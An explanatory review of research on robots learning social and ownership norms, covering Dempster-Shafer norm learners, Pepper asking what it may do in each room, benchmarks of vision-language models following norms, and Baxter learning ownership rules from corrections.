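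The weights also determine how quickly the system learns. With p2 = 0.9, a single yes takes the interval from [0, 1] to [0.9, 1], so the system could be called a one-shot learner. But a single no after that takes the interval to [0.09, 0.1]. Olson and Forbus use a different combination rule but similarly give every sentence their system reads a mass of 0.9. One statement is then enough for the system to believe a norm, because its designers decided to trust statements that much. The formulas can't determine whether that trust is sensible, because it depends on who is speaking.

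### Two agents at the boardroom door

Sarathy and colleagues tested the learner on a simulated walk from a library into a boardroom. Two agents received the same observations in the same order. One always knew which room it was in. The other was unsure around the threshold, so it counted the observations it made there towards both rooms to different degrees. The observations were answers from the survey of 360 people and covered reading, talking, walking and listening in both rooms, computer use in the library only, and drinking in the boardroom only.

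| Action and room | People who approved | Agent sure of its context | Agent unsure at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, library | 100% | [0.63, 1.0] | [0.75, 0.97] |
| Talking, library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking, boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking, library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
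| Using computers, library | 95% | [0.60, 0.96] | [0.36, 0.98] |
| Using computers, boardroom | No data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

The agent with information about its context learned that the norms for talking and walking differ between the library and the boardroom. It had data for ten of its intervals, and all ten contain the share of people who approved. Its intervals without data remained at [0, 1].

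The remaining uncertainty does not reflect people's imperfect agreement, although Sarathy and colleagues write that it does. Everyone approved of reading in the library and people were divided about talking there, but both intervals are 0.37 wide, and all the others for which this agent had data are within 0.01 of that width. Dividing the lower bound by (1 − width) gives a better estimate of the share of people who approve than the centre of the interval, which Sarathy and colleagues suggest using. The centre for reading is only about 0.82, even though everyone approved. For talking in the library, the division gives 0.27 ÷ 0.63, or 43%, almost exactly the true figure.

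For talking in the library, the second agent's interval of [0.57, 0.78] excludes the correct value of 0.42. It is much narrower than the first agent's interval, which misleadingly suggests better evidence. An agent that trusted it would conclude that talking in a library is more or less acceptable.

This happened because the agent used each observation from the threshold twice, to narrow the intervals for both the library and the boardroom, although the observation came from only one of them. If every answer counts equally, narrowing an interval from a width of 0.37 to 0.22 takes about one and a half times as many answers. The agent therefore seemed to have about 50% more evidence than it really had, and the extra evidence was partly about the wrong room.

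The order of the observations made the second agent's estimates for the library less accurate, because the boardroom came last and recent answers weigh most. Judging by the reported intervals, boardroom answers supplied over half of the weight behind its estimates for talking and walking in the library, while library answers supplied only about a fifth of the weight behind its estimates for the boardroom. The boardroom estimates are therefore much closer to the truth.

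The format includes a number for how reliable an observation is, which Sarathy and colleagues intend to cover the agent's confidence about its context. But with a clear answer, this number appears in both the top and the bottom of the conditional formula and cancels out. A designer can lower p2 for doubtful observations so that they count for less, but each one still narrows the interval. Treating part of a doubtful answer as missing would be safer. If the agent hears a yes and thinks there is a 50% chance that it concerns the library, it could use [0.5, 1] for the library instead of [1, 1]. The interval would then narrow far more slowly, and might not narrow at all.

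The entries for computers show that missing information can make an agent less certain. People had given no answers about computers in the boardroom, so some of the observations the second agent assigned to the library were blank for computers. Its interval for the library is 0.62 wide, compared with 0.36 for the first agent, so this time the agent with worse information was also less certain, as it should be.

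Sarathy and colleagues propose that agents could discover such errors by comparing intervals, and might count as agreeing if their intervals overlap. By that test, these two agents agree about talking in the library, since both intervals include the values from 0.57 to 0.64. Comparing the intervals' centres, which they also suggest, shows the difference a little better (0.46 against 0.68).

### From survey answers to a real library

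Each "observation" in this test was one person's set of yes and no answers about six actions, rather than anything the agents saw people do. Such answers are far more informative than a glimpse of a stranger in a library. Someone reading a book presumably thinks reading is permitted, and the format counts this as a yes. But not doing something doesn't count as a no, so a robot that learned permissions from behaviour alone would collect many yeses and hardly any noes. With p2 = 0.2, ten people chatting at the checkout desk would give talking an interval of [0.89, 1], even in a library where most patrons disapprove. To learn of their disapproval, the robot would need signs, reprimands or direct answers, and it would have to give these more weight than ordinary behaviour, whereas the experiment weighted all sources equally.

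The learner also needed quite a lot of evidence. In the companion paper, it received answers from 30 people for each of two scenes, and its intervals started wide and narrowed gradually. Questioning 30 people about every new room would be disruptive. Three-year-olds need far less evidence, partly because they seem to expect norms, whereas this learner starts without that expectation.

The designers supplied the lists of rooms and actions. Malle and colleagues call the question of what makes two contexts the same or different one of the hardest in cognitive science, and they note that their eight scenes were unusually distinct. Eight kinds of restaurant would be harder to tell apart. A robot that treats a library's reading room, stacks and checkout desk as three contexts gets about a third of the evidence for each, but if it treats them as one, it will average the whispering in one place with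 the conversation in another.

Within a room, what the system learns about one action doesn't change its estimate for any other. It can have learned that yelling is forbidden in the library and still have the interval [0, 1] for singing. Internally, it considers combinations of yeses and noes, of which there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, for 14 actions. Sarathy and colleagues say that this allows it to represent connections between norms, such as those against yelling and talking. But when the answers are clear, the update for each norm depends only on what people said about that norm, so the connections make no difference.

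*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) shows one way to generalise. Its system represents actions in logic and has background knowledge about which actions are special cases of others. If a user named Karli says "Do not share my medical records", the system infers that it must not share her prescriptions either, because prescriptions are medical records. One sentence can therefore cover actions that nobody mentioned, if someone has already told the system how the actions are related. Karli can also add an exception later.

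Olson and colleagues also consider what an agent should do when it knows nothing, which the interval alone doesn't determine. They let the designer choose between two defaults. Sensitive actions, such as passing on personal information, are forbidden unless permitted, while simple ones, such as walking or sitting, are permitted unless prohibited. A robot needs a default like this if its interval is [0, 1] for singing in the library or [0.27, 0.64] for talking.

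### Politeness norms

The same mathematics also applies to polite requests. A customer who asks a waiter "Could I have some water?" is requesting water, not asking whether it is possible to have some. Linguists call such sentences indirect speech acts because the speaker means something other than what the words literally say. In *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020) used the 2017 learner to work out what people mean by such sentences in different settings.

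They replaced the kind and the action with a sentence and an intention, so a norm now has the form "if someone says this sentence in this context, they want that". These norms are conventions about meaning, not rules about what people may do, though a robot that misunderstands them will seem rude. First, 163 people wrote down what a speaker might mean by sentences such as "Can you get some noodles?" Then 37 people on a college campus chose between six interpretations for each of five sentences. They did this in two of four settings, which varied by place (a restaurant or a friend's house) and by whether the listener was working as a waiter.

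When the listener was a waiter, 84% of respondents thought "Can you get some noodles?" meant the speaker wanted the listener to get them noodles, and the learner's interval was [0.572, 0.840]. 62% thought the speaker wanted to order noodles, and the interval was [0.453, 0.721]. All six intervals were about 0.27 wide, which is expected if the width depends only on the number of answers. Two interpretations with 43% support each received slightly different intervals, [0.343, 0.610] and [0.308, 0.576], presumably because the yes answers came at different points in the sequence.

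To decide which norms a robot should adopt, Wen and colleagues accepted those whose interval was centred above a threshold. A lower threshold gives the robot more norms, but they expect the robot to ask for clarification more often. They accepted 115 norms with a threshold of 0.5 and only six with a threshold of 0.81.

None of those six specifies both the place and the listener's role, and judging by the number of answers, probably none could have. Norms that applied to all settings were based on 74 sets of answers, those with one condition on around 37, and those with both conditions on at most 20. If 37 answers leave an interval 0.27 wide, then 20 answers with the same weights leave one about 0.49 wide, so even complete agreement would produce an interval of about [0.51, 1], centred at 0.75. The threshold rejected the most context-specific norms because they had less evidence, regardless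 of what people had said. Wen and colleagues mention that the threshold could be applied to the upper end of the interval instead. Specific norms could then pass, but so would any norm that nobody had yet given an opinion on.

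## A robot that asks what it may do in each room

The agents that walked from the library into the boardroom existed only in simulation, and their designers gave them the list of rooms and the answers about what was allowed in each. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ali Ayub and Alan Wagner used the same norm format on a real Pepper robot. Pepper had to learn what a library or a kitchen looks like and then ask a person what it may do there.

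### One visit

An experimenter drives Pepper into a room, such as a kitchen. The robot turns its head from side to side for 20 seconds and films what it sees. A neural network converts each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar-looking scenes.

Pepper compares these vectors with its stored centroids. Each centroid is the average of a group of similar images from one kind of room. A kind of room can have several centroids, since two bathrooms may look nothing alike. If the nearest centroid is further away than a fixed threshold, Pepper says it doesn't know this kind of place. (One sentence in the paper states this rule backwards.) Otherwise, a small classifier picks the most likely category and Pepper says its guess aloud. Either way, the experimenter then types in the correct name.

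The robot then merges each new image into the nearest centroid for that kind of room, or starts a new centroid if none is close enough, and deletes the images. This saves memory, but a classifier retrained only on kitchens would soon forget libraries. Pepper therefore generates artificial feature vectors for the old rooms, based on their centroids and on how widely the original images varied, and retrains the classifier on these together with the new vectors.

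Finally, Pepper asks up to three yes/no questions. It picks at random which of its six actions to ask about (talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking). In the test, all its questions were about permissions. Learning a location took about 58 seconds, 11 of which Pepper could spend on the way to the next room. The questions took about 10 seconds more.

Pepper learned that it may not "watch" in a bathroom, which means capturing images with its camera. It had already filmed the bathroom for 20 seconds before it asked, so it would have been better to ask at the door.

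### How well it knew the rooms

The test covered ten locations on the Penn State campus from five categories: bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper recognised a new category as new in four of five cases (80%) and named a known category correctly in four of five (80%). With so few cases, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

The labeling mistakes did not affect the norms Pepper learned, because the experimenter corrected every label before the questions began. Without these corrections, Pepper would have stored answers about a kitchen under "office", or followed the office's norms in the kitchen.

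Pepper could often recognise a kind of room after a single visit, but much of the learning had happened beforehand. The network that produced the feature vectors had been trained on Places365, a large collection of labelled scene photographs whose categories include all five kinds of room. Pepper was mostly learning names for differences the network could already detect. A place the photographs don't cover, such as the corner of a care home where residents line up for snacks, would have been a harder test.

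### One answer and complete certainty

The first answer about an action sets its interval to [1, 1] for a yes and [0, 0] for a no, so one person's first answer leaves no uncertainty. A later answer that contradicts it moves one end to 0.5. For example, the experimenter said in the first library that Pepper may not talk quietly and in the second that it may, which changed the interval from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5].

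Ayub and Wagner took the format from Sarathy and colleagues, but these numbers can't come from the weighted update that Sarathy and colleagues describe. The table compares the numbers with the results of that update when old and new evidence have equal weight.

| Answers so far | Pepper's interval | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|
| None | No entry | [0, 1] |
| Yes | [1, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| Yes, then no | [0.5, 1] | [0.25, 0.5] |
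| No | [0, 0] | [0, 0.5] |
| No, then yes | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 0.75] |

Pepper's interval has no width after one answer and widens when the second answer contradicts the first, whereas the weighted interval narrows with every clear answer. Pepper's interval also stays on the side of the first answer, while the weighted interval moves towards the latest. The paper gives no formula for Pepper's rule, so it is unclear how a third answer would change Pepper's interval.

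Widening the interval after a contradiction is reasonable, since a robot that has heard both yes and no should be less sure. The initial certainty is the real problem, and the paper's own results show how little it means. Six actions in five kinds of room make 30 possible permissions. Pepper ended up with intervals for 24 of them, 18 completely certain and six based on contradictory answers. The six must have taken at least two answers each and the 18 at least one each, which makes 30, and ten visits with three questions each allow no more than 30. Every permission Pepper was certain about therefore rested on a single answer. Whenever it asked the same question in a second room of the same kind, it got the opposite answer. (The paper's text says Pepper never asked about watching in a library, although its table has an entry for it, so the count may be off by one.)

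The experimenter gave all the answers, basing them on earlier survey results. Some of the contradictions may be realistic, since survey participants were also divided about talking in a library. Others are strange. The intervals imply that the experimenter told Pepper in the first classroom that it could neither talk quietly nor be quiet. Pepper also learned that it may not talk loudly in classrooms, so every option was forbidden. A person would have questioned this, but Pepper learns about each action separately and could not detect the conflict.

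*What am I allowed to do here?* leaves acting on the norms to future work, so the test doesn't show whether Pepper would have behaved better in a library afterwards.

### Choosing what to ask, and whom

Choosing questions at random wastes some of them. With three random questions on each of two visits, a robot never asks about a quarter of its six actions on average. If Pepper had always asked about an action it hadn't yet covered, 30 questions would have been exactly enough for all 30 permissions, but it would never have discovered any disagreement. A sensible compromise might be to ask first about whatever the robot is about to do and ask again where a mistake would be serious.

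Ayub and Wagner (2021), in *Continual Learning of Visual Concepts for Robots through Limited Supervision*, describe a related method in which a robot asks about the objects least like those it already knows. *Task Matters* (2025) found that people ask about preferences first when a household task is defined by its result, but explore several topics in parallel when the process matters.

A robot could skip many questions if it could predict when common sense was enough. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) tried to predict this using 3,000 simulated living-room scenes in which people had rated how appropriate nine robot actions would be. The system relies on a language model where it predicts that people will agree, and asks for an explanation where it doesn't. Its best classifier was right 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and human judges were right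 45% of the time.

The explanations themselves were more useful. Ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correlated at 0.34 with people's ratings, and adding explanations such as "there is a child next to the robot" raised this to 0.52. But each explanation came from the person whose rating the model was predicting, so it was partly a hint about that rating.

The answer a robot gets also depends on whom it asks. In *StARS*, Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026) used the same scenes to predict individual people's ratings. Their best model that used only the scene reached a correlation of 0.31. This rose to 0.57 when the system also learned about each rater, from an average of about 20 scenes that person had rated. Some of the gain may only reflect that certain people give higher scores for everything. Even so, one person's yes, which Pepper treated as proof, is weak evidence of what a whole household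 accepts.

### Recognising the room without being told

Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, have made the first half of Pepper's task much easier. In *The World According to a Social Robot* (2026), a Pepper connected to a model from Mistral recognised a kitchen, a bookshelf and a garden, and referred to them in conversation. But it couldn't tell what was on the stove until somebody put a cooking pot in view of its camera.

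Such models can also judge behaviour. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a robot work out several collision-free paths, then let a small vision-language model choose the most considerate one. In four kinds of situation, the robot spent less time in people's personal space than the alternatives it was compared with. The small model had learned its social judgement from larger ones, so it applied common norms rather than those of a particular building.

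A robot may know a common norm and still not follow it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 550 simulated scenes, each showing a robot's view and giving it an ordinary goal, such as reaching the other side of a road. The robot could reach the goal whether or not it followed a norm, such as using the crosswalk, and the instructions didn't mention the norm. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. When the instructions stated the norm, compliance rose to 63.8% overall, and from 0.7% to 71.3% for staying out of private rooms.

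To find out what the models were missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help:

| Help given | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% |

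The description worked almost as well as the rule, even though it stated no rule. Gemini evidently had most of these norms already but failed to identify what made them relevant. The comparison slightly favours the description, because a person had picked out the details that mattered, while nobody had checked whether the five retrieved norms fitted the scene. Still, the result suggests that recognising a context involves more than naming the room, since a robot can classify a room as a kitchen without registering whose lunch is on the counter.

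### Local norms

NormAct mainly tests whether a robot recalls common norms at the right moment. Learning what people accept in a particular kind of place is a different problem, and the closest successor to the 2020 Pepper study needs far more training data for it. In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 2,000 synthetic images of a Pepper robot in a home and five office spaces. People had rated the same nine actions in each image. The network processes the room and the people in it separately, then combines the two to predict the ratings. It learns one space at a time and keeps 60 earlier examples to retrain on.

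The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings. The best of three vision-language models that had not been trained for the task reached 0.22, but all three were tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about the leading models. A version of the network that looked at the whole image, without separating the room from the people, reached 0.53, so the separation made little difference. The network trained on about 120 images per office space, with nine actions per image and roughly three raters per action. That is over 3,000 individual scores per space, compared with the six answers Pepper got per kind of room. The network learned the average opinion of outside raters about a type of office, which may not be the opinion of the people who work in a particular one.

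Stating a household's rules is much quicker. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used vision-language models to control a simulated household robot. One part of its benchmark follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The robot receives the household's rules and has to apply them in 100 short episodes. Success rates ranged from 27% for a small open model to 87% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7.

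A model might have done well here just by knowing Korean customs. To check, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, for example. Seven models had passed 57 of 77 attempts at the original episodes, and they passed 56 of those 57 again under the reversed rules. These models can therefore set aside a common norm when a household states a different one. But they were given the rules in writing and didn't have to infer them. Following written rules only helps in households that can list them, and the care home's residents have never written theirs down.

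## A robot that learns ownership rules from reprimands

Each answer Pepper got covered one action in one kind of room, so it learned nothing about cases it hadn't asked about. Tan and colleagues' system for Baxter, a two-armed robot, learns more from a correction. If someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!" as the robot reaches for a mug, the system stores the mug's owner, the ban on picking it up and the general rule separately, and can sometimes infer one from another.

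### What the robot stores

A general rule looks like this:

forbid trash if ownedBy any

The rule means that the robot must not throw away an object that belongs to anyone it knows. Each rule combines an action with conditions (predicates), such as who owns the object (ownedBy), its colour (isColored) or where it is (inArea). A rule without conditions bans the action in all cases. Rules can only forbid actions, and the robot treats everything else as allowed. It therefore starts free to throw away anything, whereas the 2017 library learner starts without classing any action as allowed or forbidden.

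Younger preschoolers showed a similar asymmetry in *Because it's hers*. After the experimenters mentioned ownership, these children often cited it to explain why using an object was unacceptable, but not to explain why using one was acceptable.

The robot also keeps a list of permissions, each recording whether it may perform a particular action on a particular object. It uses these permissions as examples from which to learn general rules. The list can also record exceptions, since Blake might let the robot handle everything he owns except his favourite pencil. The robot checks the list before it acts.

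The robot stores the probability that each person owns each object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people can own things together. If Alexis and Blake both claim a wallet, the robot records both as owners. If nobody has claimed an object, the robot estimates the owner with kernel logistic regression, a statistical method that gives similar objects similar probabilities. The robot compares the object with others whose owners it knows, using their position, their colour and when each person last handled them.

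The robot's uncertainty about who owns an object also makes its rules uncertain. If the robot knows only Alexis and is 75% sure that the wallet belongs to Alexis, the rule above forbids throwing the wallet away with a strength of 0.75. The robot obeys if this strength exceeds a threshold that its user sets. A sensible user would choose a low threshold for throwing things away, since doing so wrongly is much harder to undo than wrongly picking something up.

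### Four ways to change the rules

Rule induction means inferring general rules from examples. Most methods for it assume a large, fixed set of examples, but a household robot gets its examples one at a time and also hears people state rules outright. Tan and colleagues therefore wrote four procedures that change the existing rules a little after each new piece of information.

| What the person provides | How the robot changes its rules |
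|---|---|
| A forbidden example: "Don't throw this away" | It starts with a rule that has no conditions, adds conditions so that the rule covers this object but as few allowed objects as possible, and adds the result to its rules |
| An allowed example: "You can throw this away" | It takes each rule that covers this object, looks for a narrower version that covers the object but as few forbidden ones as possible, and cuts that version out of the rule |
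| A stated prohibition: "Don't touch my things" | It adds conditions until the rule covers as few known allowed objects as possible, then adds it to its rules |
| A stated permission: "You can throw away anything in that box" | It adds conditions until the permission covers as few known forbidden objects as possible, then cuts it out of every rule |

All four procedures use beam search, which tries many combinations of conditions but keeps only the few most promising at each step. They change the rules only if the best result makes few enough errors on the examples so far. If a stated prohibition conflicts too much with those examples, the robot drops it, and the procedure has no step for telling the speaker.

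The following example traces four corrections by hand. Tan and colleagues don't specify how the search chooses between rules that fit equally well, so the example assumes it picks the one with the fewest conditions.

| Correction | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|
| "Don't throw that away" (Casey's red mug) | forbid trash |
| "You can throw that away" (a red can that nobody owns) | forbid trash if ownedBy any |
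| "Don't pick up my things" (from Casey) | forbid trash if ownedBy any; forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey and not inArea sink |
| "You can throw away anything in the box" | forbid trash if ownedBy any and not inArea box; forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey and not inArea sink |

After the reprimand about the mug, the robot has no examples of things it may throw away, so even a complete ban on throwing things away fits the evidence. The can, which it may throw away, shows that this ban is too broad. The robot then looks for a difference between the two objects. Both are red, but only the mug has an owner, so the robot narrows the ban to owned objects.

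It could just as well have excluded everything that isn't Casey's, which would have left "forbid trash if ownedBy Casey". Both rules have one condition and fit both examples. A correction about something of Blake's would decide between them, but until then the choice depends on how the programmer wrote the search.

The robot makes the third correction if Casey once let it pick up a plate from the sink. Casey's new rule would forbid that, so the robot adds an exception for things in the sink. If the plate was white, "except white things" would fit equally well. A person would guess that the sink matters, because people generally want their dirty dishes cleared away, but the robot doesn't know this.

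The robot accepts the permission about the box as stated because nobody has forbidden it to throw away anything in there. If someone had previously stopped it from throwing away a scarf in the box that belonged to Casey, it would have narrowed the permission, perhaps to things in the box that aren't Casey's, before accepting it.

### Why a stated rule can shrink but not grow

The procedures for stated rules can only add conditions, so the robot can narrow Casey's "Don't touch my stuff!" but can't broaden it to "Don't touch anybody's stuff". Tan and colleagues justify this with two maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to give as much information as the listener needs and to keep it relevant. Speakers leave out conditions that are obvious from the context, but someone who wanted everybody's belongings left alone would be unlikely to say "my". The size principle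 relies on similar reasoning, since it also favors a narrow rule over a broad one when all the evidence fits the narrow rule.

Grice's maxims explain what Casey meant, but the robot also needs to know what the household expects. If Casey objects to a robot handling her things, Blake may well object too, and a considerate guest would be careful with both people's belongings. Tan and colleagues agree that a robot should learn this broader norm, but their system can learn it only from further corrections. When someone forbids it to touch one of Blake's belongings, it starts a new search from a rule with no conditions. If that search produces a ban covering everyone's belongings, the system deletes the narrower rule about Casey's as redundant.

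In a demonstration described in Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people's stuff*, Xuan Tan played with only the red blocks on a table, then told a robot named Baxter to throw everything away. When Baxter reached for a red block, Tan said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter cleared the table but left all the red blocks alone. One reprimand protected them all because the robot already had a method for guessing that similar objects belong to the same person.

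Then Jake Brawer told Baxter to throw away the block that Xuan Tan had just claimed. "Sorry, I am forbidden to throw it away if it is owned by Xuan," Baxter replied. Brawer said the block belonged only to him, and Baxter threw it away. The rule protected only Tan's belongings, and the robot accepted the latest claim of ownership, so anyone could have got rid of Tan's things by lying. The robot should at least have asked Tan before doing something irreversible.

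### From a ban to an owner

A robot that knows it must not throw away other people's belongings can also reason in the opposite direction. If someone stops it from throwing away an object whose owner it doesn't know, the object probably belongs to somebody. The system calculates this with Bayes' rule:

probability that Casey owns it after the ban = probability of the ban if Casey owns it × earlier probability that Casey owns it ÷ overall probability of the ban

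The robot gets both probabilities of the ban from its own rules. Suppose its only rule is "forbid trash if ownedBy any", and it estimates a 30% chance that Casey owns a certain pen and an independent 20% chance that Blake does. If Casey owns the pen, the rule certainly forbids throwing it away. The overall probability of a ban is the chance that at least one of them owns the pen, which is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. After hearing the ban, the robot puts Casey's ownership at 0.3 ÷ 0.44, or 68%, and Blake's at 0.2 ÷ 0.44, or 45%.

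The result changes if another rule already explains the ban. If the robot also knows that it must not throw away red things, and the pen is red, the overall probability of the ban is 1 and the probability that Casey owns the pen stays at 30%. If none of the robot's rules about throwing things away mention ownership, it can't learn anything about owners from a ban.

This inference works only if the robot's rules cover the real reason for the ban. If someone declares a soda can off limits because it is still half full, but the robot's only rule is about ownership, the robot will conclude that the can probably has an owner. If Casey is the only person it knows, the calculation becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1, so a single ban makes the robot certain that the can is Casey's.

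The calculation also leaves out who spoke. Four- and five-year-olds tend to think that whoever grants or refuses permission to use an object owns it. If Blake says "Don't throw that away", a child might suspect that the object is Blake's, but Baxter's estimate would be the same no matter who said it.

### Changing the rules or the beliefs about owners

Suppose someone forbids the robot to throw away an object that it thinks nobody owns. Either the object has an owner, or there is a rule the robot hasn't learned yet. Tan and colleagues use a threshold to choose between these explanations. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the current rules, the robot tries to learn new rules. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and changes its estimate of who owns the object.

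With fewer than ten permissions, a single conflict exceeds the threshold, so a robot in a new home changes its rules first. With ten permissions, it takes two conflicts, and with 20 it takes three. It makes sense for a new robot to doubt its rules more than an experienced one. But the threshold doesn't depend on how plausible the alternative is. A robot that estimates a 45% chance that the object has an owner should be much readier to revise its belief about the owner than one that estimates a 1% chance.

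Tan and colleagues would have preferred to use Bayes' rule to infer rules and owners together, but they had no principled way to assign each rule a prior probability. A later learner that Tan built with Oldenburg does assign these probabilities.

The system is designed to avoid counting the same evidence twice. It can use its guesses from colour and position as a starting point for inferring an owner from a ban, but it doesn't use the inferred owner to learn more rules or improve those guesses. Otherwise, a rule could lead to a belief about an owner that then seemed to confirm the rule.

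### Learning from 20, ten or five blocks

To measure how well the system learns rules, Tan and colleagues simulated a table with 20 coloured blocks and three agents. Each agent owned five blocks, and the other five belonged to nobody. The robot had to learn not to throw away blocks that had an owner, not to pick up agent 2's blocks and not to collect red blocks.

The robot received the correct permissions for all, half or a quarter of the blocks. (The paper's text gives the middle fraction as 75%, but its results table gives 50%.) In one version it knew every owner, and in the other it was only 40% to 80% sure who the owners were.

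The table shows accuracy, followed by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here, both measure how well the robot predicts prohibitions. All figures are averages over 100 trials.

| Blocks with permissions | Accuracy / F1, owners known | Accuracy / F1, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.889 / 0.840 |
| 10 | 0.945 / 0.875 | 0.842 / 0.724 |
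| 5 | 0.787 / 0.523 | 0.761 / 0.519 |
| No learning, everything allowed | 0.583 / 0.000 | 0.583 / 0.000 |

The score of 0.995 shows that the system can find rules that summarise what people have told it. It doesn't test the robot's predictions, because the robot already had permissions for all 20 blocks. The results with ten blocks are more impressive, because when the robot knew who owned the blocks, it usually learned rules with much the same meaning as the real ones.

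With five blocks, the rules it learned often meant something quite different. The baseline of 0.583 also makes these results look better than they are. A robot without learning is right about 25% of blocks for throwing away and 75% for each of the other two actions, which averages 58.3%. But three quarters of the blocks have an owner, so a robot that refused to throw anything away and allowed everything else would be 75% accurate without knowing who owned what, barely worse than the learner's 78.7%. If the learner's score includes the five blocks it had permissions for, and it got all of those right, its accuracy on the other 15 was only about 72%. Its F1 of 0.523 is still well above the 0.29 that the robot with the fixed policy would get, so it learned something about which blocks were off-limits.

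No learner could have done very well with so little evidence. In about 24% of random samples of five blocks, none is red, so the permissions provide no evidence of the rule about red blocks. In about 19%, none belongs to agent 2. A child might guess that a rule about one person's belongings applies to everyone's, or might wonder whether colour matters, but the system has no such expectations.

Uncertainty about owners lowered accuracy by about 10 points when the robot had all the permissions, but by less than three when it had a quarter of them. With five examples, the shortage was evidently the bigger problem. The scoring may also have made uncertainty more harmful than necessary. When the robot learns a rule from a forbidden example, it tries only to keep the rule from covering allowed objects. If it isn't sure who owns those objects, it can always improve its score a little by adding another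 condition, and may end up with rules that are too narrow.

### Learning during a task

In another test, the robot had to collect or throw away all 20 blocks except where a rule forbade it. It began with no rules and didn't know who owned anything. Each time it acted wrongly, or wrongly held back, it was told whether the action was allowed and, if ownership mattered, who owned the block.

| Task | Mistakes with learning | Mistakes without learning | Final rule accuracy / F1 |
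|---|---|---|---|
| Collect everything allowed | 6.30 | 8.75 | 0.975 / 0.937 |
| Throw away everything allowed | 6.32 | 15 | 0.877 / 0.812 |

Learning reduced mistakes by 28% when the robot collected objects and by 58% when it threw them away. A robot that refused to throw anything away would have made only five mistakes, one for each unowned block, compared with the learner's average of 6.32. That robot would be useless, though, and the learner made some of its mistakes before it had any chance to learn. The final rules are therefore better evidence of success than the number of mistakes.

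The feedback was also ideal because the simulation corrected every mistake. The robot recorded its decision as right if nobody corrected it, which was safe under those conditions. In a home, it might throw away a photograph while everyone was out and record that decision as right. When it later searched for rules, it would look for ones that left similar photographs unprotected.

Tan and colleagues didn't usefully test what may be the system's most interesting ability, inferring an object's owner from a ban. They gave the robot both owners and permissions for half of the blocks and had it predict the owners of the rest. It was 90.4% accurate when it used only colour, position and handling times, and 89.7% when it also learned rules and drew inferences from them. The inferences couldn't help much because the robot already knew the owner of every block for which it had a permission. Tan and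 colleagues say that the robot inferred the right owners when it received only permissions, but they give no figures because they consider this a direct consequence of applying Bayes' rule correctly.

The 90.4% figure also depends heavily on the simulation's setup, which was tidier than a real kitchen. Each agent's blocks lay close together, and owners handled their own blocks 100 times as often as those of others. Matthias Scheutz, who helped develop the 2017 library learner, told Science News that it was an open question how well the system would work in more realistic settings, but called it a good "first stab".

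### What the designers supplied

In a demonstration, Baxter learned not to pick up anyone's belongings from three forbidden blocks and one allowed block. That seems close to the speed of a three-year-old, but the robot knew the owners beforehand and had only a few kinds of condition to consider, including ownership. It could not have learned a rule about fragile objects or sentimental value from any number of examples unless its designers had added a suitable predicate.

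Stated rules are even quicker to learn, because the speaker has already done the generalising. Learning "Don't touch my things" after hearing it once is useful, but it is different from inferring a rule from one example.

The rules also cover only the robot's own actions. Baxter could learn not to throw away Tan's block, but it couldn't recognise that Brawer would be breaking a rule by doing so. The children who corrected Max the puppet could recognise when someone else broke a rule. The system also can't represent borrowing, which lets someone use a thing for a while without owning it, or obligations such as returning a lost wallet.

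### Working out who owns what

Later systems have concentrated on identifying owners. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested a system called COIN on 34 household objects in a simulated family of three. COIN gives a language model each person's role in the family and a history of who used what, and asks the family when it is uncertain who owns an object. They compared it with a simple method, which they describe as in the style of Tan and colleagues, that assumes an object belongs to whoever used it last. Baxter combines this cue with colour, position and what people say, so the comparison doesn't test the whole Baxter system.

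| Objects | Owners exactly right, last-user method | Owners exactly right, COIN |
|---|---|---|
| Used only by their owner | 100% | 98.0% |
| Sometimes borrowed | 60.0% | 98.7% |
| Shared | 11.1% | 100% |
| All | 58.8% | 98.8% |

COIN asked about 28 questions to achieve this, almost one per object. Without questions, it was right about only 57.4% of the objects, slightly fewer than the last-user method. Most of its advantage therefore came from asking people. Baxter can benefit from asking too, since it accepts ownership claims.

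Constant questions would get annoying, and a robot that stays in one place for weeks can learn a lot by watching. In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) had a four-legged Spot robot watch people in an office without asking them anything. The robot goes to rooms where it predicts it will see people using things, and a language model uses the accumulated records to classify each object as belonging to someone, shared or without a clear owner. Drinking from a mug counts as stronger evidence than holding it.

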